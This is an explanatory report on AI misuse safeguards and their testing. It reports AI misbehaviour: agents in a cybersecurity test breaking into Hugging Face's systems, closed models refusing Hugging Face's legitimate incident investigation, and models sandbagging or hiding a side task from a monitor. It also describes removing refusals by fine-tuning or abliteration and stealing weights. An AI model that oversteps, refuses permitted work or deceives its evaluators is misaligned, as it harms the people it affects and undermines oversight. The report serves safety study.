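A scale helps people respond to a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for its models, so it also needs to notice when that happens. It therefore required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. The requirement was unpopular, and Anthropic relaxed it with Fable 5.1. It is building a system that will store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Without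 their data, Anthropic will presumably find it harder to investigate an attack.

### Theft, staff and fine-tuning services

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours because it ran every copy, but it would have no such control over a stolen copy of a model. A thief could run the weights of Mythos 5 without classifiers, monitoring or account checks, and could then remove the trained refusals with the methods used on open-weight models. In its own assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic allowed for a significant chance that a determined state would manage this.

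Developers try to make the weights hard to read and move. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A large model's weights are so big that a thief would need a long time to copy them at the restricted speed, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

Employees whose work gives them access to helpful-only models or tests without safeguards don't need to steal anything. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio use them too. To address this risk with Astra, OpenAI monitored every internal use in which the model had tools. Partners are also a risk. VKTR published a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to what it called "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" days after its launch.

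A model without its full safeguards can also cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI tested its production safeguards afterwards and believes they would have prevented the attack. It then paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. A developer that switches off safeguards to measure capability needs another way to contain the model during the test.

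Some developers offer fine-tuning services, which let customers train a closed model further on their own data. The customer never receives the weights, but the training changes them and may weaken the model's refusals.

Checking the customer's data for harmful examples isn't enough to preserve a model's refusals, because the Safety Gap study found that training on safe answers alone can also remove them. The developer could test each customised model for refusals before the customer uses it. It can also keep its classifiers around the model, since the model still runs on the developer's computers. If the model had lost its refusals, the classifiers would have to prevent most of the harmful output.

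### What happens to open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any of these controls. The developer can't see the requests, ban the user or add a filter later. The only remaining safeguard is the behaviour trained into the weights. The Safety Gap study showed that fine-tuning and abliteration could remove most refusals without removing the knowledge the model had refused to share.

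Few people need to remove safeguards themselves, because others publish models with them already removed. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By late September, Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, had counted more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. This count covers a broader category than abliterated models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6,000.

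The modified versions also appear sooner after a model's release. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, the average delay fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three. A modified version of one Alibaba model was available within a day.

#### Tech Against Terrorism's test

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism released the results of a test of 134 models. The National reports that the researchers used 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. ENTER.CO describes these as a little over 200 requests, each in three versions. In one, the user openly claimed to be a terrorist; in another, the request was part of a covert operation; and in the third, the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

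CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test of 134 models. A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the most serious subjects. Of the 134 models, 81 (about 60%) failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and two passed provisionally.

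Under this rule, a model that fully answered one mass-casualty request and refused the other 626 would fail, despite refusing more than 99.8% of them. There are good reasons to be strict about such answers, but the pass-or-fail result groups models that refuse almost every request with models that refuse none, so the scores are more informative.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released, and an abliterated version, modified to remove its refusals, scored about 3. All 13 of the modified models in the test failed. Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so their developers had trained them to refuse reasonably well, but the modifications undid that training.

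The unmodified models were vulnerable in a different way, since their answers depended on who the user claimed to be. Users who claimed to be terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who claimed to be safety researchers. These averages presumably leave out the modified models. If 13 of the 134 models had answered as freely as the altered Llama, they alone would have brought the figure for claimed terrorists close to 10%.

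Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, says that a model like this has merely "been made polite". That is a little unfair, because some of the requests may have been reasonable for a real researcher to make. But the model can't check whether a user is a researcher, and anyone can claim to be one. This is an argument for checking identities outside the conversation to decide who gets more help, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.

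Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its test measures whether a model gives the requested answer, not whether anyone could use that answer to carry out an attack, CBS News reports. The altered Llama's score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that it is more dangerous than a modified version of a much larger model with a score of 10. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and some of its answers may be vague or wrong. Judging the danger would also require testing the model's capability, ideally in a trial with people.

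Tech Against Terrorism described the results of an earlier pilot in stronger terms. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the pilot tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts. About a third of the answers contained usable content, and two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of the dangerous requests. The organisation called this meaningful help compared with an ordinary web search, but the pilot had no human participants, so it couldn't measure uplift directly.

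Some answers in the pilot also opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. In one set of results, 15% of answers did this and another 57% were refusals. A test that searched for apologetic phrases would have counted both kinds as safe.

Little evidence so far shows that terrorists use modified models, and Tech Against Terrorism found none apart from one extremist chatbot. It has recorded more than 30 cases in which an AI tool assisted an attack or a plot, but the best-known, a car bombing in New Delhi in November 2025, involved research with ordinary ChatGPT. WXXI News mentions a pro-ISIS chat room user who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. Because people run these models on their own computers, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that terrorists don't use them.

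### Testing a model before publishing its weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should assume that someone will try to make the model more dangerous, and can try to do so itself first. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called "malicious fine-tuning".

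For biology, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to act as an agent in a coding environment, where it solved capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its own closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but it didn't go substantially beyond what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

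Both comparisons support the decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 suggests that even a hostile expert could not turn gpt-oss into a model above the danger threshold, and the comparison with other open-weight models suggests that the release would add little to what an attacker could already download.

The second argument becomes risky when every developer uses it. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the best one available, so each release looks acceptable, but after ten releases attackers have a far better model. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't rise with each release.

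Both comparisons can become outdated. OpenAI tested what it could achieve with the training methods of 2025. The weights will still be available when people have better methods, and OpenAI can't withdraw them if its estimate was too low. A cautious developer would therefore want the altered model to be well below the threshold. OpenAI wouldn't need to run this experiment on a model like Astra, because it already judges Astra to be above the Critical cyber threshold.

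University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes a tool that engineers there developed with FAR.AI to test how well safeguards resist removal. They used it on 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of all of them. This test doesn't replace the gpt-oss method, because a model whose refusals are easy to remove may still be able to provide very little dangerous information.

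Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure how hard it is to remove each model's safeguards and to publish the results. That would be useful if some models took much longer to strip than others, since needing a few weeks of expert work would deter many people. But the safeguards failed in all 21 cases, so developers would do better to assume that the refusals will be removed and concentrate on what the model can do without them. Tech Against Terrorism also recommends filtering hazardous text out of the training data, which could reduce those capabilities.

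### The dispute over open release

The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. In an article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley argues that people can probably remove the safeguards of any open-weight model, which makes a release "potentially catastrophically irreversible". When Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off and bring it back with a new filter. Meta can't do that with the copies of Llama 3.1 on other people's computers. Its use policy forbids harmful uses, but Meta can't see whether anyone breaks the rules.

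The same permanence is one of the attractions of open-weight models. Fable 5's customers around the world lost access to the model in a single evening because of a US government decision. An open-weight model they had already downloaded would have kept working. They also wouldn't have had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which matters to hospitals, law firms and anyone else with confidential material.

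Supporters of open models also object to the power that closed ones give their developers. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals, told the US broadcaster NPR, in the article that WXXI News carried, that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. He worries that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Project Glasswing does give abilities that everyone else lacks to about 200 organisations that Anthropic chooses. But Weidmann's remedy would also give those abilities to criminals, perhaps before defenders had time to prepare.

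Research is a stronger reason to release model weights. Outsiders can't retrain or edit a closed model, so much of what is publicly known about refusals, including the Safety Gap results, comes from open-weight models. Police can use models without refusals to simulate possible attacks, and security researchers use them to study malicious software.

Hugging Face needed a model without full safeguards after OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers. It tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but they refused because they misclassified the work as an attack, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that for this reason people shouldn't treat "abliterated" as a synonym for "harmful". Access programmes for defenders are meant to prevent such refusals, but a company in an emergency may not have joined one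 yet.

How much open release matters for the worst risks depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government, estimates that the gap is less than a year, according to WXXI News. If the same is true of cybersecurity, open-weight models could have abilities similar to those of Mythos 5 by the middle of 2027. The restrictions on Mythos 5 would then have given defenders about a year to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar tool.

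Tech Against Terrorism says it doesn't want to end open release. It proposes that when a modified model fails an independent test, hosting companies keep it out of search results and ask anyone who wants to download it to verify their identity. Jernite objects that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. An identity check seems a modest burden for a researcher, and it would stop some people who are only looking for a ready-made model. It would do little against anyone prepared to make their own, because free software can remove a model's refusals, in a few minutes if the model is small.

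## Which results do developers publish, and what do the rules ask for?

A developer can test its model with and without safeguards, but everyone else depends on what it chooses to publish. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that companies should report both how much each leading model could help someone cause harm when it has no safeguards and how reliably it refuses harmful requests when it has them.

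### Four combinations of capability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether they have dangerous capabilities without safeguards and whether they reliably refuse dangerous requests with them.

| Dangerous capability | Refusal | Release through an API | Release of the weights | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe | Little harm |
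| Absent | Weak | Probably safe, but later models need better safeguards | Probably safe | Little harm |
| Present | Strong | Possible, with restrictions | Unsafe | Serious, so the developer must invest in security |
| Present | Weak | Not until the safeguards are stronger | Unsafe | Serious |

The paper doesn't discuss open release and theft for every combination, so some entries in the last two columns follow from its reasoning.

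A dangerous model is fit for even a restricted release only if it refuses harmful requests, which a capability test alone doesn't measure. A developer that relied only on a refusal test might publish the weights of a dangerous model it should have kept private, because the test doesn't distinguish that model from a harmless one that refuses equally well. Bowen and colleagues also want highly reliable safeguards before a developer offers fine-tuning on a dangerous model.

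Bowen and colleagues advise developers to measure a model's failures to refuse harmful requests even when the model is not capable enough to do damage, because those failures can warn of how the same safeguards would perform on a more capable model. This is sensible if the next model gets similar safety training, but less useful if the training changes a lot. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on known biology jailbreaks would have been a very poor forecast of GPT-6 Astra's.

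### The 2025 case study

Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on four models that were among the best at the time. They estimated capability from the 400 or so mild chemistry questions described earlier. To measure refusal, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, then kept the 39 that Llama Guard, a filter model, classified as unsafe.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
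|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

Whether these models are safe to release depends on how much chemistry knowledge counts as dangerous. If the limit is 60% accuracy, GPT-4o is dangerous and often fails to refuse, so OpenAI should strengthen its safeguards before any release. o1 is equally dangerous but might be safe to offer through an API, and the other two might be safe as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four are acceptable. GPT-4o is then probably fine to release as it is, and its compliance is only a problem for its successors.

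In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call their limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary, and nobody has shown that either corresponds to a real danger. xAI gives a human baseline of 43% on the same chemistry benchmark, so a model could score well above it and still count as harmless under the 60% limit. Grok 4.20, which xAI released in April 2026, scored 90% and would count as dangerous by either the baseline or the limit.

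The set of 39 requests is also too small to check a 20% compliance limit reliably. If each answer were either a success or a failure, 15% compliance would mean 6 of the 39, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 30%. GPT-4o's interval would run from about 36% to 66%, so the study is good evidence that GPT-4o complied more often than the others, but it can't establish that the other three were below 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy is also close to the 60% limit, with an interval from about 50% to 60%.

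The suggestion that Claude and Gemini might be safe as open-weight models is the weakest of the conclusions. Someone with the weights could train the model further in chemistry, and the multiple-choice score only measures the model's knowledge before that training. The case study still illustrates well how the capability and refusal results interact. o1 looks the same as GPT-4o on capability alone and the same as Gemini on refusal alone.

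### Is one good argument enough?

The main objection comes from the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. A developer can make this argument by showing either that the model can't give dangerous help, whether or not it refuses, or that the safeguards reliably stop such help, however much the model could give without them. Once the developer has established either point, more testing won't make the release any safer.

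Further tests also take up the time of biologists and red-teamers, who could be testing a more dangerous model instead of confirming that a harmless one refuses. A developer without a helpful-only version would have to make one just for the report, and that version would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think strict access controls can manage it.

Anthropic considers it less important to decide exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold once the required protections are in place. It takes this approach to CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons.

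Bowen and colleagues reply that test results have uses beyond approving one release. A developer needs capability results to decide how strongly to protect the weights, and refusal results to find out whether its safeguards will be good enough for later models.

The safety-case view is convincing only while the setting stays the same. An argument that the safeguards hold usually covers the deployed system, not stolen weights run without filters. An argument that the model can't do harm depends on testers having found everything it can do, and a better prompt or tool may reveal a capability they missed. Since either argument can fail, it is useful to have both.

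Anthropic's view makes sense for a threshold whose protections it already applies, but capability still needs to be measured. Mythos 5 had the CB-1 protections, but Anthropic still had to make a difficult judgement about CB-2. Readers also learn little from a precautionary rating about how far a model exceeds the threshold, which affects how much damage a failed safeguard would cause.

OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its own process, though for a different purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, the company's safety-case process calls for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. That evidence concerns what the model does on its own, so it can't replace tests of what a malicious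 user could get from the model.

### What developers disclose

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry in early 2025, only OpenAI had reported detailed results both with and without safeguards, in its o1 system card. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and said whether they had crossed its thresholds. It didn't say how often those versions refused, and it published no comparable tests of the released models' safeguards.

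Google ran its dangerous-capability tests on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5. It said the model refused more often than its predecessors but didn't give a rate. At the time, customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 through Google's cloud service with no restrictions on the training data, so they could easily have removed the refusals.

Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected meaningful uplift. Readers couldn't tell whether the tested version refused requests. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models it described as "without guardrails" still refused requests. Alibaba published a brief refusal test for Qwen-2 that covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek published no safety tests for V3.

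Later that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about dangerous capabilities. The table combines the institute's findings on Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies with information from the 2026 system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

| Developer and model | Published about dangerous capabilities | Were the safeguards off? |
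|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Detailed scores | In many tests, with a helpful-only version or with production safeguards off |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Detailed scores, some adjusted for refusals | In most biology tests for the Critical threshold |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (2026) | Scores, mostly on public benchmarks | Labelled "pre-mitigation", but the meaning is unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Scores compared with its own thresholds | Not specified in the comparison |
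| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Some detail on cyber tests, almost none on weapons | Not specified in the comparison |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | Only that the final safety tests used the released version | Probably not |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Nothing | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Nothing | – |

The five entries from 2025 are about a year old, and those companies may disclose more about their newer models. Even so, the disclosures differ widely. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported testing whether their models could automate AI research. Google also disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks but hadn't reached the threshold itself.

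The Future of Life Institute notes whether a developer ran its final tests on the version it released. This matters because a model can change a lot between an early snapshot and release. But knowing which version was tested doesn't show how far refusals lowered the scores.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish much more about their helpful-only and deployed models than the 2025 survey found. But they still rarely run the same test on both versions and report the scores together, which is the easiest result to interpret. Anthropic came close with its influence-campaign test of Opus 5, and OpenAI gave paired scores on three of Astra's biology tests. In most other areas, they measure capability with one test and refusals with an unrelated set of requests.

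#### The Grok 4.20 card

xAI's card for Grok 4.20 looks like what Bowen and colleagues asked for. It has refusal results in one part and capability scores in another, and xAI says it measured the capabilities "before safeguards are implemented". But it also says that all results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, and it lists refusal training among its safeguards.

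If xAI ran the capability tests on the deployed checkpoint, the model had already learned to refuse, and "pre-mitigation" probably means only that the input filter was off. If it tested a version from before the refusal training, the scores come from a different checkpoint than the one people use. The multiple-choice scores would probably be similar either way, because models seldom refuse such questions. The choice of checkpoint could matter more for the 53% score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges that the model completes as an agent.

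The refusal results are hard to connect with these scores. Grok 4.20 broke xAI's policy on almost none of several thousand harmful chat requests, and on 1–2% when the user tried a known jailbreak. The violation rate was 30%, without a jailbreak, on AgentHarm, a test in which the model has tools and a user openly asks for help with fraud, cybercrime or harassment. xAI gives no separate rate for cybercrime, so readers can't tell how much of the hacking skill measured by CyBench an ordinary user could get.

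For chemistry and biology, xAI reports only that its input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge. It gives no rate, and no result for indirect requests. In its discussion of the capability scores, xAI wrongly says that Grok 4.20 did worse than the human baseline on a test about cloning genes. The published scores are 67% for the model and 60% for people.

#### Less disclosure for open weights

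Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai were among the developers that disclosed least in 2025. Capability without safeguards matters most for their models in the table because the weights are public, so anyone can remove the refusals. For an open-weight release, the most useful result would be the model's score after an expert has tried to make it dangerous, which OpenAI measured for gpt-oss.

Bowen and colleagues recognise that full disclosure could be risky, since detailed results might show attackers which models to use and for what. As a minimum, they would accept a statement of whether a model crossed each threshold. Developers would give the details confidentially to a government institute, which would publish a summary. That is a reasonable compromise, provided the thresholds are public, because it is hard to check a claim that a model stayed below an undisclosed score.

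### What company policies require

OpenAI's release rules once included this comparison. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each kind of danger before and after mitigation, on a four-level scale from low to critical. The company planned to run the same evaluations on both versions. To find the worst case without mitigations, it planned to test base models with carefully chosen prompts and also test versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse.

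A model with a pre-mitigation rating of high or critical needed stronger protection against theft. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) shows that these rules still applied in February 2025.

OpenAI intended to look for the worst known case after mitigation too, which should have included jailbreaks. But a post-mitigation rating of "low" could still mean either that the model couldn't help an attacker or that nobody had yet managed to jailbreak it.

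OpenAI replaced this system two months later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and both describe capability. A High model keeps that label however good its safeguards are. Before releasing it, OpenAI has to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The requirements differ by subject:

| Subject | Required at High |
|---|---|
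| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

The new system distinguishes more clearly between what a model can do and how well OpenAI controls it. But readers have lost a rating that put the model with and without safeguards on the same scale. They now learn that a model is rated High and that OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient, and they have to look for the evidence in the system card. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the author also regrets the loss of the low and medium levels. The author concedes that these levels had little practical effect, but found them helpful for thinking about how dangerous different models were.

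The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside commentary, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security requirements it then introduced, says that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met them, and announces a planned revision of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards it required.

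OpenAI did slow down, which was the purpose of the rule. But it had to decide what would be safe enough for a Critical model when it already had one it wanted to release. Requirements are more credible when a company writes them in advance, because it doesn't yet know which product they will delay.

OpenAI has since released another model at this level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that selected customers got the model in November 2026 through an access tier for authorised security work, such as developing exploits. The 2023 rules might also have allowed this, since they counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation. But OpenAI would have had to rate the remaining risk as medium or lower, and outsiders could have challenged that rating.

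Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, also bases its weapons thresholds on capability. Its Risk Reports also assess risks inside the company, including those from helpful-only models.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", or CCLs. An update to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a risk assessment that ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

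### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code's second draft came close to requiring what Bowen and colleagues propose. They report that it asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations, and to test its capabilities separately from its propensities, including its refusals.

Under the final Code, published in July 2025, developers should also give independent evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if there is one.

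METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company might follow the Code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based it mainly on the Code but added suggestions of its own. Its hypothetical developer assigns a model to a risk tier according to capability, applies mitigations, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer would need results from the helpful-only model to choose the tier, and results from the model with safeguards to judge the remaining risk.

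METR's example for biological weapons also avoids an arbitrary cut-off, by presuming that a model is in the dangerous tier if it does about as well on biology tests as models that their developers already treat as that dangerous as a precaution, such as Claude Opus 4. The presumption lasts until better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. A model in that tier needs refusal training, filters and identity checks for advanced biology, and the developer can't publish its weights. These are METR's suggestions, and the Code doesn't prescribe them.

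In the example, the developer must protect a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as some existing open-weight model. Protecting a weaker model would achieve little, because a thief could download a better one.

The public may see much less than regulators do. In METR's example, the company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports "as necessary". Bowen and colleagues cite Article 92 of the AI Act, which also lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models themselves, through an API or, where necessary, by examining the source code. They consider this power most important when a company's own documents aren't enough.

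California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm but had no explicit requirement for results with and without safeguards. The governor vetoed it. California later passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both the Californian law and the EU Code. It covers foreseeable risks that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. That threshold is lower than the one in OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

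Under the legal framework, OpenAI decides whether to release a model based on the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, it won't deploy the model without further mitigations. It also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. Recording these conditions is a good rule when people keep trying to break the safeguards, because a new jailbreak can invalidate a decision that was correct when OpenAI made it.

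OpenAI thinks monitoring for harmful manipulation after release may work better than testing a model for it beforehand. Anthropic tests for it before release, using simulated influence campaigns. A regulator comparing the two companies' models would have a score from Anthropic and mainly a description of monitoring from OpenAI.

### What outside testers receive

In early 2025, outside testers worked mostly with safeguarded models. Bowen and colleagues found that METR and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) generally used the versions available through an API, and suspected that companies hadn't given the testers anything else. Refusals may therefore have lowered some scores.

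Access has improved for some testers since then. SecureBio received helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The UK institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks. The Future of Life Institute also lists the UK institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, as partners in replicating Anthropic's alignment tests on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

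xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. Some tested which harmful requests it refused, and others looked for deception and scheming. The card doesn't name the evaluators or report what they found. An early snapshot is also less suitable for testing refusals than for testing knowledge, because a little more safety training can change a model's refusals considerably before release.

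Bowen and colleagues want governments to require developers to give official testers access to model versions without safeguards, under strict security and confidentiality rules. The testers could then check conclusions that the public has to take on trust, such as Anthropic's judgement that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was far from able to run an influence campaign on its own.

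## Which risks do both kinds of test miss?

Testing a helpful-only model keeps refusals out of a capability score, but the score still depends on how well the testers use the model. They may choose poor tools, stop too early, or fail to notice that the model is deliberately underperforming. Tests of the deployed system mostly measure how it responds to harmful requests, so they can miss harm that an agent does during a permitted job or that a user suffers from a conversation that breaks no rules.

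### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, can greatly change a test result. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it ran one AI research task with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

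Testers can sometimes tell that they have not drawn out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that this was clearly the case when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could plan to misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it. This undermined the company's confidence in the result, and it had no other test of this ability ready.

Testers also limit how much computing power an agent may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising this limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models presumably make better use of long runs, so a fixed limit would understate their ability more than that of older models.

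Researchers can't easily tell how much a test has missed, because nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability. They can get around this by hiding an ability they know a model has and then trying to recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind.

The researchers trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a weak model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The usual password was an ordinary sentence about reading the problem carefully, placed before and after the problem. Anyone who didn't know the password would have taken the model for a weak one.

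The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore it fully, and training on one locked skill could unlock others. When they had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. The choice of password made very little difference.

This is encouraging for developers who train a model further before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but less so for those who only make a model compliant, since training it to comply isn't the same as training it to do the task well. Good demonstrations may also be hard to get for the most worrying tasks, where even specialists may not know the answer. The researchers had created the weakness through fairly simple training, so one that developed on its own might be harder to remove.

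In December 2025, AISI reported on a game in which one team made models that hid their abilities and another team tried to identify them. The game tested ten detection methods, but the second team couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who only wants an accurate capability score, because the developer needs the higher score either way.

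### Models that hold back or recognise the test

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters most for helpful-only models because testers rely on them for the highest capability scores. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged when researchers gave it a motive, so Anthropic had good reason to look for the same behaviour in Opus 4.6.

Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. For any test it had run on the helpful-only snapshot, it sampled only that snapshot's transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpfulness, and for any sign that the model had considered them. A researcher reviewed every transcript with a non-zero sandbagging score or a fairly high score for anything else concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

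If a random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains no sandbagging, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. But this limit only applies to sandbagging that the grader would recognise. The limit is also higher for the helpful-only snapshot, because only some of the transcripts came from it. If 250 did, its limit would be about 12 in 1,000.

Anthropic therefore also looked for tasks on which the model got worse during training, as it might if it had learned to sandbag partway through. Of about 200 tasks, its performance clearly dropped on eight. Three of these were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks that later safety-trained snapshots often refused. The helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse them and scored highly. Developers keep such models to measure abilities that refusals would hide.

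Three other drops had ordinary explanations, such as a quirk of the model's behaviour in short contexts. The remaining two were on weapons-related tasks with very few refusals. Anthropic doesn't fully understand them, though a brief investigation suggested they were harmless variation. This method can't detect a model that has held back equally throughout training, or one that keeps improving but by less than it could.

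Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could escape both checks if the model never mentioned it. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing it in their reasoning. That argument was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but it gets weaker as models reveal less in their reasoning. In a sabotage test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

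OpenAI found that, when instructed to, GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra does this uninstructed.

A model that recognises a test could also distort the results for its safeguards by refusing more often than it would in real use. Anthropic tried to measure this in Opus 4.6. It recorded the model's internal activations for pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. The difference between the activations gave a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and Anthropic weakened that direction while the model worked.

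One of the four directions Anthropic tried in its automated audits had a moderate effect. The model said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompts. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally do, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions had much smaller effects.

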